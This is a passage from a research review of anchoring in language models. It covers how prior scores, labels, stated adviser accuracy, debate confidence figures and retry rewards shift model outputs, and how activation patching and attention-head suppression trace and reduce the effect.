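Knowledge can't fully explain the low indices. If GPT-6.1 Sol had ignored the anchors on the 80% of questions it could answer correctly and copied them on the rest, its index for reliable sources would have been about 0.2. The index was 0.43, so the model probably moved away from some answers it would otherwise have gotten right. The same knowledge didn't prevent anchoring when the number was attributed to a reliable source, which suggests that the word "random" partly explains the low indices. The comparison is rough because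 the 80% comes from a separate set of only ten questions.

Neither of the two formal tests found a statistically significant effect. Jhang had decided in advance that an index of 0.10 was the smallest effect worth detecting. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the whole interval lies within 0.10 of zero, so a larger average effect is unlikely on questions of this kind. The test of gpt-oss-120b was too imprecise to support a similar conclusion, because the data are compatible with both no effect and an almost total one. Jhang warns against treating these results as proof that the effect is absent, and planned no test that could have provided such proof.

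### Why a harmful shift matters whatever its cause

The usual reply to this view is that the harm is the same whatever the cause. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* takes this position about its own results. Whether the models anchored, copied or followed instructions, the prompt supplied part of the answer that Count-F1 then scored. Similarly, if a grader rejects a good revision after reading "Prior score: 2.0", the writer loses the same work whether the grader misjudged the text or tried to be consistent with the earlier score.

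This reply is a good answer to anyone who dismisses a shift as an artifact of the prompt. Software builds prompts from fixed templates, so an artifact of a template affects every case that uses it. A template that states an expected number of errors will produce padded or shortened lists of errors for as long as it stays in use.

The cause does matter for predicting what happens under a different prompt. Vaccaro's grid gives good reason to doubt that an index measured with one wording applies to another, so a team that wants to know whether a prior score affects its grader has to test it with the team's own prompt. The cause also affects which remedy is likely to work. If a model treats the number as an instruction, saying that the number is not a target may be enough. If it copies the number, a different answer format might help. But if the number changes how the model reads the text, an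 instruction to ignore it may help as little as Wilson's warning helped people estimate the number of physicians in the phone book.

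## What happens when scores are placed in a model's context

A model judge can read the work it is rating, so an earlier score should affect its rating less than an anchor affects a model's guess at an unfamiliar quantity. Kapetanovic and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether an earlier score still affects the rating. Other researchers have tested the effects of the stated accuracy of advice, the confidence figures that agents exchange, and rewards for earlier attempts, with quite different results.

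### Random prior scores and eight model judges

The study used 20 tasks, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. GPT-5.2, which was not one of the judges, wrote one answer to each task. The researchers asked it for competent but not exceptional work and replaced any answers that were uniformly excellent or poor. The 20 answers stayed the same throughout, so a change in a judge's average rating had to come from the rest of the prompt.

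Every prompt contained the task, an answer and a rubric for rating that answer from 0 to 5. One version contained nothing else. A second also told the judge that the answer was a revision. A third mentioned the revision and added an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score. The researchers drew this score at random between 0 and 3.99 because they were imitating a workflow in which answers that score 4.0 or more pass and don't return to the judge.

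Each judge rated every text 100 times with each version at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's word choices are). The 8 × 20 × 3 × 4 × 100 = 192,000 requests produced 185,271 valid ratings. The table shows each judge's total score effect (its average rating with the score block minus its average without it). The last column gives the change in the percentage of ratings that reached 4.0.

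| Model judge | Total score effect | 95% interval | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
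| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its ratings most, by about 0.7 points, and accepted far fewer answers. Llama-3.1-8B hardly changed its average rating, and the rise in its acceptance rate could be due to chance. The smallest of the three Llama models moved much more than the other two, so model size does not explain the differences.

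A judge's average shift also doesn't reliably predict how many answers it will reject. Gemma-2-9B's ratings shifted by only 0.07 points on average, but its acceptance rate fell by 5.7 percentage points. Llama-3.2-3B's ratings shifted more than three times as much, but its acceptance rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. A small shift can lead to many rejections if a judge's ratings cluster at the acceptance threshold.

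The intervals depend on the 20 texts much more than on the number of ratings. Rating one summary another hundred times makes its average more precise but doesn't show how the judge would treat a different summary. The researchers therefore calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the texts within each category. Claude's interval is wide because its ratings fell much more on some texts than on others.

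The average effect was weakest for code review, at −0.05, compared with −0.28 for creative writing, −0.32 for summarization and −0.34 for factual answers. A judge's ability to check the work doesn't seem to explain the difference, because factual answers can also be checked and had the largest drop. With only five texts in each category, the weak effect for code review could be due to the particular code samples used.

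Another possible explanation is that many answers started near the top of the scale, where ratings have more room to fall than to rise. The researchers checked the 60 combinations of judge and text that averaged between 3.0 and 4.5 without the block. The block lowered the average in 50 of them, and the mean change across all 60 was −0.23. Starting near the top of the scale therefore can't explain the whole effect.

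All three interpretations of anchoring predict this main result. To tell them apart, we need to know whether the ratings depended on how low the prior score was.

### The value of the score and its presence

Kapetanovic and colleagues examined this most closely with GPT-4.1, using one creative-writing text on which the block had a large effect. They set the temperature to 0 and used prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. The average rating was 5.00 without the block, 4.80 when the prompt only mentioned a revision, and 4.36 with the full block.

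The researchers also recorded the probabilities that GPT-4.1 gave to the first digit of its rating. Adding the block lowered the probability of a 5 from 0.926 to 0.000 and raised the probability of a 4 from 0.074 to 1.000. Raising the prior score by a whole point changed these probabilities by only about 0.0002. The researchers describe this as a threshold-like pattern, in which adding the block has a large effect but the value of the score has very little.

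However, the first digit is too coarse to show whether the value mattered. Suppose that GPT-4.1 had moved a quarter of the way from 5.00 toward each prior score:

| Prior score | Rating after moving a quarter of the way |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.00 |
| 2.0 | 4.25 |
| 3.0 | 4.50 |
| 3.9 | 4.73 |

All four ratings begin with a 4, and their average is 4.37, almost exactly the average the researchers observed. A steady pull toward the prior score would therefore produce nearly the same digit probabilities as a threshold. Telling the two apart would require the full ratings for each prior score.

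In the study, GPT-4.1's rating of another text, a summary about relativity, rose by 0.27 for every extra point of prior score. The prompts differed only in the prior score, so this slope isolates the effect of the number itself, unlike the comparison with and without the block. The slope works like an anchoring index of 0.27.

A pull of that size is enough to explain the whole drop on this text. GPT-4.1 gave the summary 4.245 on average without the block, and the four prior scores averaged 2.475. Moving 0.267 of the way toward them would lower the rating by:

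0.267 × (4.245 − 2.475) ≈ 0.47

The actual drop was 0.43, which shows no sign of an extra penalty for being a revision, although the calculation assumes that the rating follows a straight line.

An index of 0.27 is also a reasonable weight for a real prior score if, by the precision formula, the earlier grader's typical error was about 1.7 times the judge's own. This supports the view that the judge treats the score as information, since nothing in the prompt revealed that the score was random. But when a warning to disregard the metadata was added for the same summary, the judge gave lower scores overall instead of moving toward the number, as the test-design view would predict.

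When Llama-3.2-3B was tested the same way as GPT-4.1 in the digit experiment, its average fell by 0.12, and the value again made little difference. The block barely affected the two larger Llama models, so their results don't show what would trigger a shift.

The study did not include any prior scores of 4.0 or more, which would be especially useful for distinguishing between two explanations. A prior score of 5.0 should raise GPT-4.1's rating of the relativity summary from 4.25 to about 4.45 if the model moves 0.267 of the way toward the number, but should still lower the rating if the model penalizes anything that looks like a revision. These results therefore don't show whether a team's judge would become too lenient if the team reused high scores, for example when checking approved work a second time.

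### Wrong labels in a compliance system

The same study tested GPT-4.1 on 441 real messages from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had labeled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited. A smaller model, Llama-3-8B, had classified the messages earlier and was right 49.7% of the time. Software can place these non-numeric labels in a judge's context just as it does a prior score.

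The researchers tested whether GPT-4.1 would correctly label the 222 messages that Llama-3-8B had mislabeled. GPT-4.1 chose the right label for 21.6% of them when it saw no earlier result, 23.0% when the prompt mentioned only a revision, and 11.3% when the prompt also included the wrong label. It repeated Llama-3-8B's error in 65.8% of cases without seeing it and in 81.5% after seeing it.

Llama-3-8B had labeled the other 219 messages correctly. The researchers assigned each one a wrong label at random and presented it as the earlier result. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 messages it had labeled correctly on its own, it changed 17 (10.2%) to the assigned wrong label.

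The judge never saw a correct label in these experiments, so they measure the harm from wrong labels but not the benefit of correct ones. In real use, the software would show Llama-3-8B's label whether it was right or wrong. On its own, GPT-4.1 correctly labeled 48 messages that Llama-3-8B had gotten wrong and mislabeled 52 that it had gotten right, so the two models were about equally accurate.

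Giving some weight to such a label is sensible. Showing the wrong labels led to 23 fewer corrections, so showing the right ones would have to fix 23 of GPT-4.1's 52 errors to offset that loss. Nobody has tested whether it would. The high agreement on errors is a reason for doubt, because a second model's label helps less when both models mislabel the same messages.

This research has no direct evidence on numeric risk ratings, and the closest substitute is its results on compliance labels. Those results are only a rough guide to how risk scores would affect a judge. A judge can copy a label such as "compliant" because it is one of the permitted answers, but it has to interpret a risk score of 0.6. Risk scores might also make a judge more cautious by raising the subject of risk. A direct test would show a judge the same proposed action with a risk score of 0.2, a risk score of 0.8 or no score,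 and ask whether to allow it.

### Advice with a stated accuracy

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, varied a number in the prompt and kept the rest fixed. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B model 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees.

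Gemma then received advice attributed to another language model. The prompt gave that model's answer and its accuracy on such questions, which ranged from 50% to 100%, and explained that 50% was random chance. There was no second model, so the researchers could combine any answer with any accuracy. In a control version, the symbols "xx" replaced the advice but the stated accuracy remained. Half of the prompts also replaced Gemma's first answer with the same symbols.

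The researchers calculated Gemma's confidence in its first answer from the probabilities of the two options. They adjusted these beforehand so that they roughly matched how often the model was right. This made it possible to work out how much the advice should have changed the model's mind. If p is the confidence in the first answer and a is the accuracy of an adviser who disagrees, the new confidence should be:

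p × (1 − a) ÷ [p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × a]

For a confidence of 0.8 and an accuracy of 60%, this gives 0.32 ÷ (0.32 + 0.12), or about 0.73, so the first answer is still the better choice. The model should switch only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. The table compares this rule with the confidence below which Gemma switched more often than not, in the version that hid its first answer.

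| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Should switch below a confidence of | Usually switched below a confidence of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gemma responded to the number in the right direction, since more accurate advice persuaded it more often. But it gave opposing advice far too much weight. When the advice disagreed with its answer, its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as the formula prescribes, compared with a rise of about 1.1 times the correct amount when the advice agreed.

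The result for 50% is the most troubling. The prompt explained that such an adviser was no better than chance, yet Gemma usually adopted its answer unless Gemma's own confidence was above 0.77. The advice itself must have caused most of the changes. The prompt also said that Gemma could change its answer, but the control version included the same sentence, and Gemma changed at most about 12% of its hidden answers there, compared with 85% after opposing advice of all accuracies.

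This is good evidence both that models use a reliability figure and that they use it badly. Gemma followed the adviser's answer, and the stated accuracy only partly controlled how readily it did so, so the result doesn't show anchoring on the number 50. The formula also assumes that the two models make independent errors. According to the prompt, the adviser had trained on the same data, so a careful reader would have trusted it even less than the formula implies.

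Gemma changed its mind in 39% of cases when it could see its first answer, and in 85% when it could not. An agent's context usually includes its earlier answers, so 39% may be the more realistic figure. Even after correction for the extra confidence Gemma gained from seeing its answer, it overweighted opposing advice by a factor of 2.0. GPT-4o also gave opposing advice too much weight, while DeepSeek 7B did not follow the advice.

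The reliability labels on search results had almost no effect on Gemma-4-31B, a newer model from the same family. One possible reason for the difference is that Kumaran and colleagues explained in every prompt what the percentage meant, including which value corresponded to chance. This is a guess, because the tasks were also very different.

### Confidence figures in debates

In a multi-agent debate, confidence figures are supposed to help agents identify the answers most likely to be right. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* proves that, in a simplified model of debate, if agents give more weight to confident answers, their average belief in the correct answer does not fall, in expectation, from one round to the next. The proof assumes that confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones.

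Language models' stated confidence only weakly distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) collected 24,500 answers to questions from the MMLU-Pro test, along with the confidence each agent stated before the debate. On a scale up to 100, average confidence was 99.45 for correct answers and 97.20 for wrong ones. An agent that reads "97" from another agent learns very little about whether the answer is correct, because nearly every answer comes with a similar number.

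Debate does not seem to make agents' confidence scores much more useful. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), agents' second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with their first-round confidence, but at only 0.10 with whether they were right. Answers with a confidence of 0.9 or more were correct about 58% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those between 0.6 and 0.7. In those debates, following the most confident agent would sometimes have led to a worse result than following a less confident one. The finding in Kumaran's *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) would explain why a model's confidence changes so little between rounds.

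A sensible agent would therefore give these figures little weight. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) tested whether showing agents these figures makes any difference. Three agents solved puzzles in which each person was a knight who always told the truth, a knave who always lied, or a spy who could do either. The agents assigned a role to everyone, discussed one person at a time and could revise their answers. In most of the debates they could not see each other's confidence scores, but in one version they could.

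After adjusting for factors such as puzzle size and the agents' initial accuracy, the researchers estimated that showing the scores raised the share of correct roles by 0.023 (standard error 0.017). The 95% interval is about −0.01 to 0.06, so the data are consistent with both no effect and a modest benefit. Agreement among the agents rose by 0.025 (standard error 0.015), which is also not clearly different from zero.

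Scores could influence individual answers considerably without changing these averages. If one agent corrects an error because of a high score and another abandons a correct answer for the same reason, overall accuracy stays the same. Wu and colleagues did not test whether agents moved specifically toward the answer of the agent with the highest score.

*CRAwDAD* (2025) examined individual answer changes in debates between two models about cause and effect. Models were more likely to change their answer when their opponent was more confident, and they often became more confident themselves after changing it. But a confident opponent may also have had a better argument. High confidence was not decisive, since the debates corrected 577 wrong answers that the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence.

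Evidence on the effect of the confidence scores agents exchange is limited. None of these experiments gave an agent the same answer and argument twice, once with a confidence of 60 and once with 95, so they cannot show how much of a confident agent's influence comes from the number.

### Rewards for earlier attempts

Retry loops show a model its previous attempts with a reward for each. The rewards could make the model more likely to repeat high-reward attempts and avoid low-reward ones. This would not be anchoring in the usual sense, because the model is trying to write a better program or solution, not estimate a number on the same scale as the reward.

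Song and colleagues argue that models learn from scores placed in their context. Their most striking result comes from the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 tried each of 100 problems 50 times and rated each step of its own solutions from 0 to 3 by how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24. When the prompt included the earlier attempts and their ratings, the model solved 90% of the problems at least once, compared with 49% when it made the same number of independent attempts.

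Most of that difference could come from seeing the attempts rather than the rewards. To test this, the researchers tried one prompt with every reward set to zero and another that removed the rewards and asked for something different each time. Performance was worse in both cases, but neither prompt was a matched control. A zero on this scale means that a step cannot lead to 24, so a record full of zeros gives the model false information. The second prompt also left out the instruction to build on the best attempts.

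Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, used stricter controls and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave Qwen-3.5-9B repeated attempts at programming problems and at ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. The record of its attempts contained true rewards, flipped rewards, random rewards or no rewards. In the flipped version, a program that passed 90% of its tests received 0.1 and one that passed 10% received 0.9.

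The model improved in all four versions and did clearly better than with no record of earlier attempts. It did as well with random rewards, or with none, as with true ones, apart from chance variation. With flipped rewards, it did slightly worse than with true ones on the programming problems. If the model had relied on the rewards, flipping them should have made it copy its worst programs and perform far worse.

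A second experiment gave six models the same five earlier attempts in every version, changing only the rewards. The researchers classified just 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem as sensitive to rewards, meaning that the model did better with true rewards than with random rewards, with flipped rewards, and with no record of attempts. This low figure is weaker evidence against an effect of rewards than it appears. The record with true rewards helped in 147 combinations. If rewards had no effect and there were no ties, true rewards would beat both random and flipped ones by chance in about a third of these, or 49. There must have been many ties, probably on problems that a model solved every time whatever the rewards, and results on those problems cannot show whether rewards matter.

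The most informative test gave Qwen-3.5-9B a prompt containing ten earlier programs and measured how often it repeated the best one and how often it repeated the worst.

| Content of the prompt | Repeated the worst attempt | Repeated the best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Attempts with the tracked reward flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |

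The model responded to the rewards, repeating the best attempt almost twice as often with a true high reward as with a false low one. But a low reward did little to stop it from repeating a bad program. Showing it the worst attempt without a reward raised the chance of repetition from 0.7% to 3.1%, and adding the true reward lowered that only to 2.5%. On a finer measure, based on the probability of every token in the program, the low reward canceled only about a seventh of the effect of showing the attempt.

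An agent that keeps a record of its failures may therefore repeat some of them, even if the record marks them as failures. Kwon and colleagues also found that shuffled or corrupted attempts helped about as much as real ones, as long as they came from a relevant task. This suggests that the record helped mainly by showing the model what kind of answer to give.

None of the three readings fits these results well. If irrelevant numbers generally distorted a model's behavior, random rewards should have done more harm. A model that used evidence well would have gained more from true rewards. Instruction following doesn't explain the results either, because the curves changed little even when the prompt included explicit instructions to explore, to exploit the model's best attempts or to reason about the rewards.

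The two studies may disagree because their rewards carried different amounts of information. In the Game of 24, the model received a rating for every step, which could identify the step where a solution went wrong, while a single pass rate for a whole program gives much less guidance. GPT-4.1 is also a stronger model than Qwen-3.5-9B, and its context included all of its earlier attempts, while Qwen's included at most ten. Yet both groups also tested ScienceWorld, where Song and colleagues found a large advantage over other methods and Kwon and colleagues found that the rewards made no difference. Repeating the Game of 24 experiment with flipped and random ratings for each step would show whether GPT-4.1 was using the numbers.

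## When models are most easily moved, and what happens inside them

A prior score that barely changes a judge model's rating of one text can greatly lower its rating of another. The difference probably depends partly on the model's confidence before it received the score. Researchers can measure that confidence in open models because they can read the probability of every possible answer. They can also alter the calculations inside the network and see whether the score still affects the rating.

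### Certainty, accuracy and a slot machine

Owusu and Feldman tested six small Llama and Qwen models, each with seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), on 50 factual questions from the Open Anchoring Quest data. They put a sentence containing a number before each question. For example, they put "The slot machine stopped on 64" before a question about Gandhi's age when he died, and a second version changed the number to 79. The control prompt contained only the question.

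For each question, the study used nine candidate answers, which ranged from 64 to 79 for Gandhi's age, and calculated the probability the model assigned to each. A model's certainty was the probability of its most probable answer in the control prompt, and its accuracy was how close its average answer was to the correct one.

To measure how much the slot machine changed the answers, they used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the changes in probability, ignoring their signs. Here is an invented example with three answers:

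| Answer | Probability without the slot machine | Probability after "64" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.10 | 0.25 | +0.15 |
| 74 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 78 | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15 |

total variation distance = ½ × (0.15 + 0 + 0.15) = 0.15

A distance of 0.15 means that 15% of the probability has moved to a different answer. A distance of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that all the probability moved to answers that previously had zero probability. The distance doesn't depend on direction, so it would also be 0.15 if the same amount had moved from 74 to 78, away from the anchor. Owusu and Feldman therefore checked the average answers separately and found that 82.5% of them moved toward the anchor.

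More certain models shifted less, with an increase of one standard deviation in certainty associated with a distance about 0.04 smaller. Accuracy made no detectable difference once the analysis included certainty, so a model that was confident but wrong about Gandhi's age shifted about as little in response to the slot machine as one that was confident and right. The main results were the same with 99 questions.

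Part of this relationship may be arithmetic. Suppose only two answers are possible and the anchor always triples the odds of the answer it matches. A model that gives each answer a probability of 0.50 moves to 0.75 and 0.25, a distance of 0.25. A model that gives the other answer a probability of 0.98 moves to about 0.94, a distance of 0.04, because tripling very small odds adds little probability. Certainty can therefore predict how much the answers will change even if it does not weaken the anchor's effect on the odds.

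A similar pattern appears in larger models and in judging tasks. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on yes-or-no judgments about code, online comments and meals. The conversation contained earlier verdicts that were mostly "yes" or mostly "no", but no anchor. The effect of this history was 0.36 standard deviations on items where the model's answers had varied without it, and 0.15 on the rest. If scores work the same way, they will influence a judge most on borderline cases, where people are also most likely to want a second opinion.

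Relying more on outside information when unsure is often sensible. *ClashEval* (2024) found that models do this with retrieved documents, which usually contain some evidence about the answer. A number from a slot machine contains no such evidence, so relying on it more when unsure is a mistake. The finding about accuracy is weaker evidence against the view that models use information sensibly, because a model cannot check its accuracy and can only go by its confidence.

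### Post-training and high anchors

Developers first train a model to predict text, which produces a base model, and then train it further in a stage called post-training. Owusu and Feldman compared base models with instruction-tuned models, trained to follow requests, and distilled models, trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

When the researchers pooled the models, certainty predicted resistance much better after post-training than before it, and they concluded that post-training strengthens the link. The results for individual models are less clear. The table shows how much the distance changed with each standard deviation increase in certainty.

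| Family | Base | Instruction-tuned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.055 | −0.053 | −0.066 |
| Qwen | −0.023 | −0.084 | −0.017 |

Instruction tuning clearly strengthened the link in Qwen but not in Llama, and the distilled Qwen model had the weakest link. Owusu and Feldman suggest that the base models' confidence scales were not comparable, which would hide the link in pooled data. Post-training may therefore have made confidence easier to compare between models without making it matter more within each one.

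High anchors changed the answers more than low ones in all six models, although the difference was statistically reliable in only four. After instruction tuning, low anchors also moved answers in a less consistent direction. The instruction-tuned Qwen model's average answer moved toward the high anchor on 86% of questions but toward the low anchor on only 50%, the rate expected by chance.

The high and low anchors were not always equally far from the true value, which complicates the comparison. Gandhi died at 78, so the low anchor was 14 years too low and the high one was one year too high. High prior scores might also influence a judge more than the low ones that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested. But a rating scale has a maximum, and most of the quantities being estimated do not, so high scores may have a different effect.

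Like the SynAnchors test with unrelated numbers, this study had no matched control, because the control prompt left out the whole sentence about the slot machine. In their next study, Owusu and Feldman worked with Wiegreffe to look inside the models, and they included a matched control.

### How researchers trace a behavior inside a network

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Units called attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, and feed-forward networks then process it at each token. After the last layer, the model turns the result into a score for every possible next token.

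Researchers use activation patching to find which activations affect a model's answer, by copying them from one run of the model into another. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains the technique with two prompts. A model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher saves the activations from the first prompt, then runs the second prompt again, replacing the activation at one token and one layer with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation was enough to change the city. If it still answers "Rome", the relevant information was elsewhere.

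A researcher can study anchoring by running a model on two prompts, one with the anchor and one without. Replacing an activation in the anchored run with its counterpart from the other run shows whether the anchor's effect depends on that part of the network. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) warns that the conclusions can depend on how researchers apply this technique and which output measure they choose.

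### Effects in the early layers

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* used a version of this technique on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers chose ten questions where their behavioral tests had detected anchoring, six with a comparison question and four with an unrelated number. They ran each prompt normally, then ran it again with random noise added to important tokens, such as the anchor and the subject of the question. They then restored one activation at a time to its normal value and measured how far the model's answer probabilities returned to normal.

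Restoring the anchor, or the words "higher" and "lower", helped only before the middle layers. These tokens generally mattered no more than the subject of the question, and the model's own reply of "higher" or "lower" hardly mattered. The researchers conclude that anchoring is shallow, meaning it happens mainly in the early layers, where the model combines tokens into basic units of meaning.

The experiment shows only when the activation at the anchor's position stops mattering, which could be well before the model finishes computing its estimate. By the middle layers, attention heads may already have copied the anchor's information to later tokens, including the one where the model produces its answer. Restoring the anchor's own activation would then make no difference, even if later layers were still using the number.

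Random noise is also a crude way to remove information. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different ways of altering the prompt can lead to different conclusions, and that some may make a model behave abnormally. The experiment that used noise covered only ten questions and one model, so its finding is better treated as a hypothesis.

### Pathways between components

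Owusu and colleagues used a stricter control. They turned 100 questions from the same data into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the correct answer and both anchors. The control prompt kept the sentence about the slot machine but replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same token length. The prompts therefore differed only in whether they contained the number or the Xs.

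They needed a single measure of anchoring to trace through the network, and chose the gap between two of the model's scores:

gap = score of the correct answer − score of the anchor answer

These are the raw scores that the model converts to probabilities. If the gap is 3, the correct answer is about 20 times (e³) as probable as the anchor answer. If the anchor reduces the gap to 1, the correct answer is only about 2.7 times as probable. The table shows the average change in the gap and how far the average answer moved, as a percentage of the range of options.

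| Model | Change in gap, low anchor | Change in gap, high anchor | Answer after low anchor | Answer after high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.12 | −0.31 | −3.5% | +4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.78 | −1.41 | −6.3% | +2.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.28 | −2.29 | −11.2% | +13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −3.69 | −7.10 | −14.1% | +20.2% |

All four models moved toward the anchor on average, even with the matched control. When the options run from the low anchor to the high one, the shifts in the last row correspond to an anchoring index of about 0.34. The gap is an imperfect measure because, after the high anchor, it shrank far more in the instruction-tuned Llama model than in the base model, even though the instruction-tuned model moved its average answer less.

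The effect also depended on the number of options. The instruction-tuned Qwen model moved in the expected direction after both anchors on 66% of questions when it had nine options, but on only 2% when it had two. The question and the slot machine were the same, so this is evidence that a test's format can largely determine whether anchoring appears.

The researchers then looked for the parts of the network that carried the effect. They compared individual components, such as attention heads, with the pathways that take one component's output to another. A network has too many pathways to swap one by one, so they estimated each pathway's importance from how much it differed between the two prompts and how sensitive the gap was to that difference.

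To check these estimates, they ran the control prompt and replaced every activation with its value from the anchored run, except in the parts they had ranked highest. If those parts account for the anchor's effect, the gap should stay close to its control value. Suppose the gap is 3 in the control run, 1 in the anchored run and 2.6 when the chosen parts keep their control values. Those parts then account for (2.6 − 1) ÷ (3 − 1) = 0.8 of the effect.

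Averaged over selections of different sizes, the best method for pathways scored between 0.92 and 0.97, and the corresponding method for components scored between 0.60 and 0.71. Random sets of pathways scored about 0.25 to 0.33. A component can send its output to many others, and only some of those connections may carry the anchor's effect. Selecting pathways keeps only the useful connections instead of all of them. Pathways also gave better results than components in earlier work on tasks other than anchoring.

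*Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) provides further evidence that no single component causes anchoring. It studied models that estimate how steeply a surface in an image slants, and disabled their attention heads one at a time, testing all 576 in one model and all 784 in a larger one. Disabling a single head never eliminated the anchoring.

The important pathways were concentrated in the earlier layers in Llama but lay in the middle and later layers in Qwen. The finding that anchoring is shallow came from a Llama model, so it may not apply to other families.

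High and low anchors worked through much the same pathways. About two thirds of the top 5% of pathways for one anchor were also in the top 5% for the other. Pathways identified with low anchors accounted for the effect of high anchors almost as well as those identified with high anchors, and vice versa. A method that blocks the effect of high scores might therefore also work on low ones.

Pathways transferred less reliably between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. For low anchors, the base Qwen model's own top 5% of pathways accounted for 0.92 of the effect in that model, while the top 5% from the instruction-tuned version accounted for only 0.29. Transfer was better for high anchors and for larger sets of pathways, so instruction tuning does not seem to create a completely new mechanism. But a developer who found a way to block anchoring in one version of a model would need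 to test it again after further training.

### Suppressing attention heads in a negotiation

Tracing can also lead to an intervention. Several of the researchers who ran the price negotiations described earlier tried one in *LLMにおけるアンカリング効果の機械論的理解と軽減* ("Mechanistic understanding and mitigation of the anchoring effect in LLMs"), a Japanese paper by Takenami (武並), Huang and colleagues (2026). They suspected that a buyer overpays because some attention heads give too much weight to the seller's opening price and too little to the buyer's own target.

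The buyer and seller were both Qwen2.5-32B, which has 2,560 attention heads. The researchers used 128 negotiation scenarios to measure how much each head attended to the opening price compared with the target price. They looked for heads whose attention shifted away from the opening price when the prompt warned the buyer about the seller's tactic. After tuning the method on another 64 scenarios, they chose the top ten heads and reduced their output to 1% of normal.

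The table shows the buyer's average score in the remaining 130 scenarios, on the same scale as in the earlier negotiations (higher is better for the buyer).

| Buyer | Seller did not use the tactic | Seller used the tactic | Seller used it and buyer was warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.09 | −0.55 | −0.34 |
| Ten random heads suppressed | −0.10 | −0.56 | −0.35 |
| Ten chosen heads suppressed | −0.03 | −0.42 | −0.26 |

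Suppressing the chosen heads raised the buyer's score from −0.55 to −0.42 when the seller used the tactic, while suppressing random heads made no difference. Suppressing the chosen heads did not noticeably harm the model's results on tests of general knowledge or of conversation and reasoning. The researchers conclude that these heads help cause anchoring.

However, the altered buyer also got better prices when the seller did not use the tactic. The unchanged buyer lost 0.46 points to the tactic and the altered buyer lost 0.39, so the intervention removed only about 15% of the tactic's effect. Much of the improvement came from better bargaining in general, perhaps because the altered buyer gave less weight to any price the seller asked for. Warning the unchanged buyer helped more than suppressing the heads did.

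The improvement may also be partly due to chance. Individual scores had a spread of about 0.6, so the 0.13 difference has a standard error of roughly 0.07 if the two sets of negotiations are independent. The reduction in the tactic's harm is even less certain. Repeating the experiment with more scenarios and several random sets of heads would give a clearer answer.

### Bias or copying

None of this tracing shows whether a pathway changes the model's estimate or only makes the model more likely to repeat a number it has just read.

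Copying is a serious possibility because language models repeat all kinds of text. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that any token in the prompt, even a single random word, becomes more probable in the answer, an effect called contextual entrainment. The effect appeared in both Llama-3.1-8B models from the pathway study, and it became much weaker when the researchers disabled a small share of the attention heads. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) found that many of the same heads in Llama-3.1-8B produce this effect whether the question is about capital cities or the parts of an object. If a model has a general mechanism for repeating what it has read, we would expect high and low anchors to share pathways, and they do.

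The slot-machine experiments can't rule out that models repeat the anchor without changing their estimates, because the anchors were always among the possible answers. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to 64, 70 and 76, for an average answer of 70. If reading "64" only doubles the odds of repeating that number, the probabilities become 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, and the average falls to 68.5. The average moves toward the anchor even though 70 and 76 remain equally likely. If the anchor had changed the model's estimate, 70 should have become more likely than 76. Researchers could test for this by comparing the probabilities of the answers that don't match the anchor, or by using an anchor that isn't among the options.

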